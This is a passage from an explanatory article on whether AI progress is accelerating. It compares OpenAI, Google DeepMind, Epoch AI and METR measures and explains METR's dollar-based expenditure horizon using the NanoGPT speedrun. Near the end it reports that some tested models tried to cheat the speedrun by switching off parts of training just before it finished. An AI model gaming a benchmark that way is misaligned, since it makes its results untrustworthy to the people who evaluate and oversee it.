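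OpenAI's preferred measure shows a sharper change. It tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text or code in data held back from training, and a lower score is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that progress on it accelerated steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributed mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

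This measure doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark tasks, but nobody knows how to convert it into ability. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results soon after an upgrade. OpenAI says it doesn't know what abilities will appear at 0.7.

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. In October 2026, Decrypt described the company's internal index as rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

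### Where the findings conflict

Epoch AI's 90% and METR's 1.9 times describe different events, although they look like the same result. Epoch AI found a change among the best public models in 2024. METR found a later change at Anthropic, and most of its comparison period came after Epoch AI's change, so they could both be right.

METR's and Google DeepMind's findings are compatible too, since they concern different companies and indices. But Google DeepMind's result is evidence against the broader claim that any company whose AI writes most of its code will progress twice as fast.

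Overall growth can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this pattern in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The best public score could likewise start rising faster if a company with fast-improving models took the lead.

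Explanations for the acceleration are harder to reconcile. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think much of it probably came from companies investing money and other resources at a faster rate. They don't settle how much AI itself contributed. METR, by contrast, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause.

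These views overlap more than they seem to. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out a contribution from spending on staff, experiments and the agents themselves. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. An economist could count that money as an input, while METR could count the agents' work as a contribution from AI. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how much progress the same money would have bought without AI, and no published data show that.

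### Dollars as a common scale

Dollars, unlike index points, have a meaning outside the test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget.

Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 spent, while an agent finds the easy improvements quickly and then gets stuck:

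| Budget | Speed-up by people | Speed-up by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| $1,500 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.3% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. If human labor cost half as much, the horizon would fall to about $1,300 without any change in the agent.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

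Six models then worked alone from a version that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Some models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

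At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, but this isn't a 22-hour time horizon. A time horizon is based on whether agents finish separate tasks, whereas the expenditure horizon measures how far an agent can improve one piece of work before a person becomes better value. A low expenditure horizon partly reflects how few easy improvements remained after the volunteers' work. The same agent might have a much higher one on a program that nobody had tried to speed up.

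The tests didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or anything newer, so they don't measure what current models can do. They also didn't include people working with AI, which is how most research happens. Someone who used an agent for the easy early gains and then took over might do better than the results in both columns of the table, but METR would need a controlled experiment to find out.
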